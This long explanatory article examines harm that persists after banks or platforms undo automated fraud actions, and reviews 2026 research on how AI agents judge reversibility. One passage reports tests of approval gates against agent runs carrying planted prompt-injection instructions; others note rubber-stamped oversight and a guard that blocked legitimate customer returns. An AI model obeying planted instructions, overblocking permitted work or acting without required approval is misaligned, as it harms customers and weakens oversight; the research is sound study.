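# Harms that persist after an automated action is formally undone

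## What is restored when an automated action is undone

Banks, payment companies and online marketplaces use automated systems to decline payments, freeze accounts and remove sellers when something looks like fraud. Some of these decisions are wrong, and the usual remedy is to undo them, for example by unfreezing the account or reinstating the seller. *Formal reversal* means cancelling an action in the system that took it. *Residual harm* is any loss from the action that remains afterwards, such as late fees, an eviction, a bad entry on a credit file or lost customers. Companies have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. An agent that assumes unfreezing an account leaves no harm behind will freeze too many accounts. Most of the evidence on residual harm comes from banking, where such errors are best documented.

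In a hypothetical case, a tenant has $2,600 in her bank account and owes $1,500 in rent on the first of the month. On the thirtieth, a fraud filter flags a $400 transfer from her brother, and the bank freezes the account. The rent payment fails. Her landlord charges a $75 late fee, sends her a notice of arrears and reports the missed payment to a tenant-screening company. She borrows money for food and pays $45 in charges. Two weeks later, a bank employee reviews the transfer, finds nothing wrong and unfreezes the account, which still holds $2,600.

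The tenant has her money back and her card works. She can pay the rent, but no longer on the first, and she is still out $120 in fees and charges. The notice still exists, the screening company still has its entry, and the landlord's opinion of her has changed. None of this is in the bank's systems, so the bank can't remove it from there.

Mistakenly freezing a bank account can make automatic bill payments fail and block access to direct deposits, as CBS News' *What happens if your bank account is frozen by mistake?* explains. In a 2025 statement to a US Senate hearing, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, wrote that automated fraud detection often wrongly cuts people off from money they need for food and rent.

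Regulators have sometimes reasoned as if reversing an action removed most of the harm. In *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explained why it had focused more on refused and closed accounts than on suspended ones: "a suspension is revocable and the harm can therefore be limited". The FCA acknowledged in the next sentence that suspensions can cause significant harm. Both statements are true of the tenant, who was harmed less than if the bank had kept her money, but still significantly.

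### The actions and their reversals

Five actions matter here, and "undoing" means something different for each.

| Action | What it does | Formal reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Declined payment | Refuses one payment | The bank clears the flag, and the customer can try again |
| Hold | Delays one payment or locks a set sum | The bank releases the payment or the sum |
| Freeze | Stops the customer from using a whole account | The bank unfreezes the account |
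| Account closure | Ends the customer's relationship with the bank | The bank reopens the account |
| Delisting | Removes a seller, product, app or account from a platform or its search results | The platform relists it |

Formally undoing an automated action can restore very little. When a bank declines a payment, it takes no money, so it has none to return. Clearing the flag that blocked the payment lets the customer try again, but that doesn't help if they were buying a ticket for a train that has since left.

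A hold delays a single payment, while a freeze blocks all the money in an account. UK rules in force since October 2024 let a payment firm delay certain payments by up to a further 72 hours if the payer's firm has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by a third party, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. A UK bank does not have to warn a customer before freezing an account, according to *Frozen accounts and blocked payments* by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms. India's central bank has proposed freezing only the disputed money in suspected cyber-fraud cases, the Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026) reported in September. Under such a rule, the tenant's bank would have frozen her brother's $400 and left her $2,200, and her rent would have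 gone out on time.

Closure, which critics call de-banking when the customer objects, is the hardest banking action to reverse, because banks often decline to reconsider it. Paying out the balance returns the customer's money but leaves the account closed, and the payment can be slow. The Senate Banking Committee minority staff's *Analysis of CFPB consumer complaints related to debanking* (2025) counted 8,056 US complaints about improper closures over three years. Some customers described waiting 30 to 60 days for their funds, and one expected to be evicted in the meantime. Nobody verified these complaints, so they don't show how often closures go wrong. The waits can also be much longer. Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, says that Bank of America closed his account with about $50,000 in it and almost ruined the business. He was suing to recover the money eighteen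 months later, according to Place's *Frozen or stolen?* (2026).

Notice periods reduce the harm of some account closures. Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* describes a UK government plan to raise the minimum notice from two months to 90 days for contracts agreed from 28 April 2026. But the minimum does not apply when the bank suspects crime, so it does not protect customers whom a fraud filter flags by mistake.

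Delisting is the platform equivalent of a freeze or a closure. Relisting makes the seller's page visible to buyers again, but it doesn't recover the orders they placed with a competitor in the meantime.

### From a score to a freeze

Fraud software scores a payment or an account, or checks it against a list of warning signs. The bank decides in advance which results lead to which action. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, models three possible outcomes for an outgoing payment: it passes, it waits for a human analyst, or the bank refuses it. The analyst has 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, after which the payment goes through.

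In one simulated set-up with a fixed rule, 52% of alerts expired before an analyst dealt with them. Scheduling the same number of staff hours to match when alerts arrived cut this to 2%. When an alert on Pix expires, the payment goes through, which is good for a legitimate customer. But a freeze usually continues if nobody reviews it.

The best-documented example is Bank of America's handling of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, which the bank paid onto prepaid cards for 12 states. The *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, describes the case. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. Before September 2020, the bank investigated when cardholders reported transfers they had not authorised, for example by comparing locations or calling the customer. It then began running the reports through an automated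 filter with three indicators. If a report matched any one of them, the bank rejected it and, for most of the following months, froze the account, so people who had reported a theft lost access to their remaining money. In an internal presentation, the bank had acknowledged that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, and that the volume made this unmanageable.

To have a freeze lifted, California cardholders generally had to prove their identity again to the state's employment department, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving 1% of its incoming calls. The only way around the department was to get a hardship complaint to the bank's executives through a legislator, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. In March 2021 the bank replaced the freeze with what it called a block, which also stopped every transaction but let the cardholder regain use of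 the card by verifying her identity with the bank directly. Both restrictions were formally reversible, but in practice it mattered a great deal whether cardholders had to go through the department or could go straight to the bank.

Institutions other than Bank of America also made it difficult for customers to get frozen accounts released. In *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 34* (2024), the CFPB described institutions that dropped or blocked most calls from phone numbers linked to frozen accounts. Customers could not reach anyone to challenge the freeze and went weeks or months without their money.

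In this process, an AI agent can replace the rule that turns a score into an action, the clerk who reviews the alert, or the clerk who answers when the customer calls. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way of describing what a bank's agent may do, and its examples give agents quite different powers for different jobs. A card-fraud system approves or declines payments within milliseconds, inside preset limits, and people learn of it afterwards. An agent that triages financial-crime alerts may only make recommendations, and may not freeze an account or contact a customer. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on using language models to sort money-laundering alerts, likewise leaves human investigators accountable for the outcome.

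Human approval is a weaker safeguard if the reviewer approves everything. Hsu and colleagues would therefore use approval logs to classify an agent. If reviewers accept its proposals by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings indicate. They also grade holds and card blocks as only "partially reversible", a more cautious starting point than the FCA's. However, an agent with the authority to lift a freeze and the ability to check a $400 transfer between siblings could have released the tenant's account within minutes, before the rent was due.

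### Why so many flagged accounts are innocent

A *false positive* is a legitimate customer, payment or seller that a system wrongly flags. False positives are common even with a good filter, largely because of factors outside the filter.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its filter catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 90 guilty accounts. It also flags 1% of 99,900, which is 999 innocent ones. Of the 1,089 accounts flagged, about 8% are fraudulent. In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are fraudulent, *s* the share of fraud that the filter catches and *f* the share of legitimate accounts that it wrongly flags, then

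share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For at least half of the flagged accounts to be guilty, this filter could flag at most about one legitimate account in 1,110, instead of one in 100.

These numbers are invented, but real ones are similar. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) describes raising a card-fraud model's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) from about 12% to 41%, which still leaves most flags wrong. On Pix, banks accept 0.0056% of transfers as fraudulent after a complaint, according to Zeimarani and colleagues. At that rate, the invented filter would stop about 50 frauds and 10,000 legitimate payments in a million transfers. The true fraud rate is higher because some victims never complain, but no bank would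 run such a blunt filter on Pix, because it would stop so many legitimate payments for each fraud.

Where fraud is common, a larger share of fraud flags will be right. The CFPB acknowledged a great deal of fraud in the pandemic benefit programmes when it announced the Bank of America case (*Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*), but it also found that the bank's filter produced wrong results for tens of thousands of California cardholders.

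A bank might accept freezing 999 innocent accounts to catch 90 guilty ones because stolen money is rarely recovered. Brazil's recovery scheme returned about 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims in 2025, so stopping a theft means acting before the money leaves. Freezing the accounts may be the right choice, but comparing an irreversible theft with a freeze that the bank can lift next week leaves out anything the 999 customers lose that unfreezing does not return.

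### What ends, what stays and what starts later

Some of the tenant's hardship ended when the account reopened. For two weeks she had been unable to buy groceries with her own money, and she had spent hours trying to reach the bank. The Financial Ombudsman Service can tell a bank to pay for such distress and inconvenience, as well as for lost money, even though the hardship does not continue after the action is undone.

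She incurred the $75 fee and the $45 in loan charges during the freeze, and they remain after it. Losses like these are the easiest to see because someone has usually sent a bill. Under the draft of the UK's payment-delay rules, a firm that held a payment would be liable for any resulting interest or charges, according to Linklaters' *UK plans to slow down payments where fraud is suspected*. The losses can be larger. The CFPB found that some of Bank of America's frozen cardholders faced foreclosure, eviction or the repossession of a car, along with late fees and interest.

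Other losses begin or grow after the reversal. Suppose that in the spring the landlord declines to renew the lease, and the next landlord turns the tenant down after reading the screening company's report. None of this loss had occurred when the bank unfroze the account, so even a generous estimate made that day would have omitted what may be the largest part of the damage. An estimate made before the freeze would also omit these losses if it stopped at the expected release date.

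Residual harm arises in three main ways, and the tenant's case involves all of them. One is a missed deadline. The timing of the freeze matters more than its length. A freeze of a few hours that prevents payment on the due date can cost as much in late fees as one of two weeks, while a freeze from the second of the month to the sixteenth would have cost her no late fee. The filter that flagged her brother's transfer had no information about when her rent was due.

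Harm can also persist through copied records. The bank can correct its own files, but the screening company's entry stays unchanged until someone corrects that too. Banks also share warnings directly, by entering *fraud markers* in databases that other firms consult. Which?'s *Locked out* describes a case in which the ombudsman treated a customer's account and her fraud marker as separate matters. The ombudsman thought the bank was justified in closing the account, but found too little evidence that she was complicit in fraud and ordered the bank to remove the marker.

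The last way harm can persist is through a change in other people's behaviour. A landlord looks for a more reliable tenant, or a seller's regular buyers find another shop and stay there. This harm is the hardest to repair because there may be no false statement left to correct. The landlord is right that the rent was late, even though the tenant did nothing wrong.

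## How AI agents decide that an action is reversible

Before an AI agent freezes an account, someone has to decide whether it may do so without asking a person. In 2026, several research groups proposed basing that decision on whether the agent can undo the action. The decision then depends largely on what counts as undoing it, a problem database engineers ran into in the 1980s.

If one change in a group fails, a database normally cancels the rest, and no other user sees the half-finished result. To guarantee this, the database locks the data, which is impractical for a job that lasts hours. *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, proposed breaking a long job into short steps and pairing each step with a *compensating transaction* that offsets it. A program that books a trip might reserve a flight and a hotel, find no rental car, and then cancel both reservations.

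The cancellations don't reverse everything, because each step of a saga is visible to everyone as soon as it finishes, which may be well before the whole job does. If the program held the last seat on the flight for an hour, another traveller may have seen a full plane and bought a train ticket. Cancelling the booking frees the seat, but by then she is already on the train. The tenant's landlord also acted on a temporary state when he charged a late fee while the rent was missing.

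### Exact inverses

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the idea to AI agents. They put every action into one of four classes:

- *No change* (they call it "idempotent"): the agent only reads something, such as a file or a web page.
- *Reversible*: an exact inverse exists, as with creating a file and deleting it.
- *Compensable*: no exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves things in an acceptable state. The agent might cancel a ticket for a fee, or send a correction after a mistaken email.
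- *Irreversible*: nothing makes up for the action, or only at a prohibitive cost. Examples are settling a payment and deleting the only copy of some data.

An action *a* has an exact inverse *a*⁻¹ if

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id,

which means that carrying out *a* and then its inverse leaves the world as if the agent had done neither.

Another of their examples of a reversible pair is setting and unsetting a flag. In a bank's database, a freeze is more or less a flag on an account. "Reversible" is the right label if the bank removes the flag a second later, but if it waits two weeks, the tenant is left with a late fee. The formula doesn't account for the time between the two actions. Zhai and colleagues deliberately leave elapsed time out of their model because an agent can't recover it whatever it decides. That is reasonable for an agent planning an event, one of the tasks they tested,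 but the delay caused the tenant's late fee.

Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. Greater intelligence doesn't let an agent unsend an email, so the way to reduce the compensation needed is to give agents tools with better undo functions. In simulated tasks where the user changed their mind halfway, an agent that went back only to the earliest conflicting step did as well as one that started over, and it wasted fewer steps by a factor of 14.6. Counting wasted steps measures the burden on the agent and its user, but not harm to other people, such as a late fee charged to a stranger.

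### Three conditions for exact restoration

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) pay more attention to the outside world. They sort an agent's calls to software tools into five classes and suggest how much freedom the agent should have with each. The last column of the table applies their criteria to a bank.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy | Banking example |
|---|---|---|---|
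| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | Reading a balance |
| R1, restorable | All the conditions for exact restoration hold | Act, then notify | Editing an internal case note |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Charging a fee that the bank can refund |
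| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also covers changes to access | Ask each time | Freezing an account |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the result or make up for it | Never act alone | Reporting a customer to a shared fraud database |

An action can be undone exactly only if three conditions hold. Someone must have recorded the full prior state. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

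When a bank freezes a tenant's account, it can restore the account later because it has a record of her balance, card settings and payment instructions. It has no record of her standing with her landlord, so its record of the prior state is complete only if nothing outside the bank counts.

The bank's setup determines whether the agent has the authority to restore the account. An agent lacks that authority if it can freeze accounts but needs an employee to unfreeze them. The tenant waited two weeks for that employee. Most of Bank of America's cardholders in California were worse off because they depended on a state department.

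The condition about outsiders fails as soon as a payment bounces. The landlord noticed the missing rent and acted on it. But suppose the bank had frozen the account at 2:00 a.m. on the tenth and released it at 2:05, with no payment due and no purchase attempted. If the agent could lift the freeze itself, all three conditions would probably hold. Whether the same command on the same account is exactly restorable therefore depends on when it runs.

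Waghmare and Sufi would still require approval for both freezes, because they place changes to access in R3. The result is sensible, although it comes from a blanket rule and has nothing to do with rent. Their treatment of outsiders is weaker. If an action notifies other people only incidentally, its class depends on whether the agent can recover the change itself, and a bank could argue that a bounced payment is just an incidental notice. They acknowledge that the line between incidental notice and intended disclosure needs clearer guidance. Fraud markers are easier to classify, because deliberately sending information to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete it afterwards. When a single command both freezes an account and reports the customer to other banks, the stricter class applies, and the agent should never issue the command alone.

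### How well the labels hold up

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software. They labelled 333 as changing nothing, 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. They drafted the labels with AI assistance.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, leaving out two for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75. Of the other 73, he rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft had. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had labeled "restorable". He agreed with that label for one of them and changed 15 to "compensable", 10 to "hard to recover" and 5 to "irreversible".

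This was a weak check because Sufi is a coauthor and mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, so the 51% match does not measure accuracy. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who might be watching and who could carry out the recovery. Those assumptions matter for a freeze, and an operator who lets an agent act alone on every "restorable" tool is relying on them.

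The protocol has its own hints, which a tool's maker can use to mark the tool as read-only or destructive. When the researchers translated these hints into the five classes, the results differed from the draft labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The hints can't express "compensable". For 61 tools, the difference determined whether the agent would have to ask a person for approval. For 20 of those, the hints would have let the agent go ahead without the approval that the draft label required.

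Even a correct label for a tool may not fit every use of it. When researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab brought the text back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In a richer text editor, the text was lost in all three.

The researchers also tested an approval gate on 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when it would have stopped the agent and asked a person. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. The gate would have stopped all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, while a simple rule of asking before any change would have stopped 18.

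This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers excluded another 18 successful attacks because they couldn't tie them to one action. All 11 extra catches came from treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible data leak. Without that assumption, the gate stopped 18 attacks, the same number as the simple rule. In the banking tasks, both caught all six traceable attacks. All the runs used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old, and nobody reran the agents to see how they would have behaved after a refusal.

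The gate would also have interrupted people often. Of 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval, compared with 118 under the simple rule. A bank employee who gets this many requests may well start approving them by reflex, the risk that Hsu and colleagues raised.

An undo function can erase other people's work even when it works as designed. In eight tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague edited it afterwards, and researchers then undid the agent's edit by restoring the saved copy. Every time, this removed the colleague's work along with the agent's mistake. A method that removes only the agent's edit kept the colleague's changes when they were in a different paragraph. When both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

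The database version is worse because the loss is invisible. The agent creates a table, someone else adds a row, and undoing the agent's action deletes the table along with the row. The database looks as it did before the agent touched it, so a simple comparison would show a perfect recovery. The same thing could happen at a bank if an analyst finds a real theft while the tenant's account is frozen and adds a second restriction. Automatically resetting the account to its state on the thirtieth would lift both the freeze and the new restriction.

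### Relative reachability

Someone has to write and check these labels for every tool. An older idea from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, is to discourage lasting damage in general, without a list of forbidden actions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly. It has no reason to walk around a vase that stands in its way. A ban on all irreversible actions would be too strict, because an agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs. So they subtract a penalty from the reward:

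total reward = *r* − *β* · *d*

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures the damage and *β* sets how much the damage matters. With a suitable *β*, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

To measure damage, they look at which states of the world the agent could still bring about. In the simplest version, R(*x*; *y*) is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from state *x* to state *y*. The penalty is then the average loss of reachability:

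*d* = average over all states *s* of max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(current; *s*), 0)

The average makes the penalty grow with the damage. If the agent lost points only for making the baseline unreachable, it would lose no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at its last step. Other baselines led to odd behavior in small simulated worlds. When the baseline was the starting state, agents took sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner could eat it, because eating is irreversible. A bank's agent trained with this baseline would have a reason to stop customers from buying houses. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, agents collected a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt and then put it back, where it would break. Relative reachability with the last-step baseline avoided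 both problems.

The last-step baseline also has to account for delayed damage. On the thirtieth, the tenant's frozen account differs from an unfrozen one by a single flag. To detect such delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues simulate both versions of the world forward, with the agent doing nothing further, and compare them along the way. The missed rent appears only after the simulation passes the first of the month.

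This penalty counts the late entry on the tenant's rental record only if someone has put rental records into the model of the world. If the model contains only the status of her account, open or frozen, the agent can still reach both states after a freeze, so *d* is 0. Adding her rental record, which is either clean or has a late entry, makes four states. Without the freeze, all four are still reachable on the second of the month, since a later freeze could put a late entry on her record. With the freeze, the two states with a clean record are no longer reachable, and *d* = (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

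If the agent can make refunds, relative reachability assigns no penalty to the $75 late fee, even if the bank never pays the tenant back. The agent could pay her $75 at any time, so it could still bring about every bank balance she might have had. Relative reachability measures what the agent could still do and ignores what doing it would cost, a shortcoming that Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge.

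The penalty only partly reflects the loss of a customer. Suppose a customer either stays or leaves, and the bank's best effort would win back 30% of those who leave. Losing one gives *d* = (0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.35, whether the customer brought in $50 a year or $5 million. Similarly, if "late entry" in the tenant's example became "evicted", the penalty would still be 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback. That would help, but someone would then have to judge how much worse an eviction is than a late entry, and the penalty was supposed to work without lists of such judgments.

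The exact calculation is also impractical in environments much larger than a simple grid world. It requires a simulator of the world and a measure of how reachable every state is from every other state. A bank, for example, has no simulator that includes its customers' landlords.

### A score with a threshold

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scores how reversible an action is from 0 to 1. A person first lists which tools undo which others and how completely. Before the agent makes a change, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it, scores each step and uses the lowest score. If that score is below 0.80, the software blocks the tool call.

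The threshold is lenient towards compensable actions. In a set of approved plans, undo steps that left some loss, such as a cancellation fee, passed with scores of 0.81 or 0.855. The default policy in *Can You Undo It?* would have required the agent to ask for approval or stay within a budget for these actions. Because only the lowest score counts, a plan with ten cancellation fees scores the same as a plan with one.

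An account freeze could easily get a perfect reversibility score. If the person who writes the list enters "unfreeze" as the exact inverse of "freeze", with full confidence, the software has no basis for rejecting the entry. Kang and colleagues warn that the system can wrongly approve an action when the list has an undo step for it but omits an irreversible effect. A bank's list would omit how a freeze affects the customer's dealings with a landlord.

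POLAR was tested on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six models. It improved the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The gains were largest for weaker models in the airline tasks. Results for the retailer mostly got worse. There POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately have wanted.

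One comparison makes even the airline gains hard to interpret. With the full system, one of the weaker models improved by 0.080. When the researchers removed the undo steps that the airline tasks relied on, so that the software refused almost every change, the same model improved by 0.087. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the model may have improved simply because it made fewer changes. Kang and colleagues accept that they haven't shown any benefit beyond that of refusing changes.

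### What developers tell their models

The companies that build the models also publish rules for them, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) listed controlling side effects among the ways to reduce the damage when a model makes a mistake carrying out a task. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents have to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

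OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Minimising harm is now one of five core values and includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Foreseeable harm is a better standard for a freeze than reversibility alone. If an agent can see that a rent payment goes out tomorrow, it can foresee a late fee, even if it can lift the freeze next week.

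Other changes have mixed effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the principle "Control and communicate side effects" had moved from the highest level of authority to the user level, where the user can explicitly override it. He regretted the move, but also reported an AI model's assessment (Claude Opus) that it changes little in practice. For a bank's agent, the user would typically be an employee. The tenant, who bears the side effects, isn't part of the conversation and can't object when the employee overrides the principle. Another of the five values, care, gives her some protection because it covers the circumstances of the people affected. A new rule at the highest level also requires models to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test.

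According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue more than OpenAI's rules do. Neither kind of document guarantees the behaviour it describes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents with user-set rules and a separate check before the agent acts. Recovery after the agent has acted gets much less attention. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers. Records of what an agent had done were clearly visible in 37, a way to recover from a wrong action in 2, and a way for people to challenge an action in 1. Developers may have recovery tools that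 they don't write about, so these numbers don't show how common such tools are. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between requests, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers and finds that undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment, is rarer still.

An undo button would be more useful if it showed what it can't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system that, before the user rolls anything back, previews which steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't offset automatically. For the tenant's bank, such a preview might read "account access: restored; rent due on the first: missed". The clerk would then at least have known that unfreezing the account didn't undo the missed rent payment.

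### Reversibility as a permission test

The best argument for a reversibility test is that it takes less foresight than estimating harm. An agent often can't tell how much a freeze will harm the customer, but it can check whether it has the authority to lift the freeze and whether a payment is due before it could do so. Operators can also test the undo function in advance, as was done in the file experiments. A working undo limits the damage even from errors nobody expected, which are likely with new systems. Judging by severity alone doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute. In the replay of recorded runs, a rule that required approval only for high-severity actions stopped 9 of the 29 traceable attacks.

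Whether an agent can undo an action has little to do with how much harm the action does. Deleting the only copy of a shopping list is irreversible but trivial, while an account freeze that the bank can lift at any time can cause someone to lose their home. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, and they don't offer their classes as a replacement for judging severity.

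In fraud work, the test also has a bias towards freezing accounts. Zhai and colleagues and *Task-State Governance* both class a settled payment as irreversible. An agent choosing between letting the tenant's rent go through and freezing her account would therefore need approval to release the payment, but could freeze the account without approval if its operator had labelled freezes as reversible. This bias is appropriate when the customer is a thief, since banks rarely recover stolen money, but it steers the agent towards the more harmful action when most flagged customers are innocent. Putting all changes to access in R3 removes the bias, but the agent must then ask a person about every freeze, including a five-minute freeze at 2 a.m.

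An agent should normally ask before acting if it can't restore the prior state exactly. Being able to restore that state shouldn't be enough for it to act without asking. For example, if rent is due from an account in the morning, the payment could fail before the agent reverses a change to the account.

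## Missed payments and other losses during an account freeze

A freeze can stop money from coming into an account as well as going out. The CFPB found that when Bank of America froze unemployment-benefit cards during the pandemic, it also refused new benefit payments. Cardholders lost access to their savings and their income at the same time, while their bills still came due.

The tenant's two-week freeze cost her $120. Suppose that nobody at the bank had looked at her account for seven weeks. With invented amounts, her losses might have built up like this:

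| Day | What happens | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The bank freezes the account | $0 |
| 1 | The rent payment fails, and the landlord charges $75 | $75 |
| 10 | She has borrowed money for food, at a cost of $45 | $120 |
| 15 | Her wages bounce back to her employer | $120 |
| 20 | Her car-loan payment fails, and the lender charges $30 | $150 |
| 25 | Her phone bill goes unpaid, and the phone company charges $10 | $160 |
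| 32 | The second month's rent fails | $235 |
| 41 | The phone company cuts her off and wants $40 to reconnect her | $275 |
| 49 | The landlord files for eviction, and the lender takes the car | Probably thousands |

Besides the evictions and repossessions mentioned earlier, some Bank of America cardholders with frozen accounts missed phone and utility payments. The CFPB didn't count how many people suffered each loss.

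### Why harm jumps at due dates

The tenant's total stays flat for days and then jumps. The only cost that grows evenly is the lost use of the money, and it is small. At 10% a year, interest on $2,600 is about 71 cents a day. Her loss after a freeze of *T* days is roughly

loss(*T*) = *r* · *B* · *T* + the sum of all *c*ᵢ

*B* is the money she can't access, and *r* is the daily interest rate. Each *c*ᵢ is the cost of missing one bill, or borrowing to cover one need, that came up during the freeze and that she had no other way to pay for. After two weeks, the first term is about $10 and the second is $120.

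Each *c*ᵢ also grows in steps. Rent that is a day late costs her $75, and if it is seven weeks late she can lose the apartment. If the bank had released her account on day 31 instead of day 33, she would have avoided the $75 charge and might have kept her home. Releasing it on day 14 instead of day 12 would have made almost no difference.

Savings prevent a missed payment only if they are large enough to cover it. With $1,600 at a second bank, the tenant could have paid the first month's rent on time, and the two-week freeze would have done her little harm beyond the time she lost. With $1,000 there, she could have bought food without borrowing but would still have been short on the rent. In the seven-week version, the $1,600 would have covered the first month but left her in trouble in the second. A bank that freezes two identical accounts for the same two weeks may do one customer no harm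 and the other a great deal, and it can't tell from the balances which customer will be harmed. Savings at the same bank may not help, because the bank can freeze all of a customer's accounts at once, as Wells Fargo did for years.

### Households whose pay came late

The best evidence that a short delay does limited harm comes from the US government shutdown of October 2013. In *How Individuals Respond to a Liquidity Shock*, Gelman, Kariv and colleagues (2018) studied federal employees whose paychecks shrank by 40% and who got the missing money within two weeks. Because only the timing of their pay changed, the researchers could separate the effect of a delay from the effect of being poorer.

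Spending fell by 58 cents for every dollar of delayed pay, but that figure overstates how much people went without. Many of the employees had little cash, and they got by partly by putting off mortgage and credit-card payments. A postponed mortgage payment counts as lower spending, even though the family still lives in the house and eats as it did before. Many US mortgage lenders charge no late fee for the first two weeks or so, which makes paying late a cheap way to borrow.

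These employees seem to have suffered little lasting damage from the delay, which supports the FCA's view that a revocable restriction does limited harm. But an account freeze is usually harsher. The employees still received 60% of their pay and could use their cards and savings. Their lenders had also heard about the shutdown, whereas the tenant's landlord had only her word that the bank had made a mistake.

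The people in the study were also unusually young. Gelman and colleagues drew their data from a financial app. About 38% of its users were aged 25 to 34, compared with 17% of the general population, and only 3% were 65 or over. Steven Tadelis, one of the economists, told the Washington Examiner that "the picture changes" if a paycheck is more than a couple of weeks late or never arrives in full, and many account freezes last longer than that.

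Many US retirees receive Social Security on a fixed Wednesday of each month, so they wait four weeks for some payments and five for others. *When Is It Hard to Make Ends Meet?* (Baugh, Leary and Wang, 2017) found that households were more likely to run short of money during the five-week gaps, and also when their income and bills fell at different times of the month.

Retirees who received Social Security on the fourth Wednesday of the month bounced fewer checks, overdrew their accounts less and took out fewer payday loans than those paid earlier, according to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Timing of Social Security Checks is Key*. They had cash in hand when rent and card bills came due at the start of the next month. Some of these households ran short even though they all knew the payment schedule in advance, whereas the tenant had no warning.

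### Bank of America's filter

Bank of America used its three-indicator filter from 28 September 2020 to 8 June 2021. The CFPB found that the bank used the filter alone to reject about 188,000 reports of unauthorised transfers from cardholders whose claims the bank had judged wrongly.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025), one of the indicators flagged claims about transactions that needed a PIN. It was crude, because any report of a stolen ATM withdrawal triggered it. A correct PIN is some evidence that the cardholder made the withdrawal, but a thief who copies a card at a tampered machine can often record the PIN too. Until July 2021 these cards had only a magnetic stripe, which is easier to copy than a chip.

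The filter flagged every ATM claim, whether fraudulent or legitimate. The earlier formula for false positives then reduces to *p*, the share of claims that were fraudulent, so a flag didn't help the bank tell who was lying about an ATM theft.

The bank also ran the filter on old claims. It reversed more than 11,000 credits that it had already investigated, approved and described to customers as permanent. Until at least December 2021 it corrected these reversals only for customers who asked.

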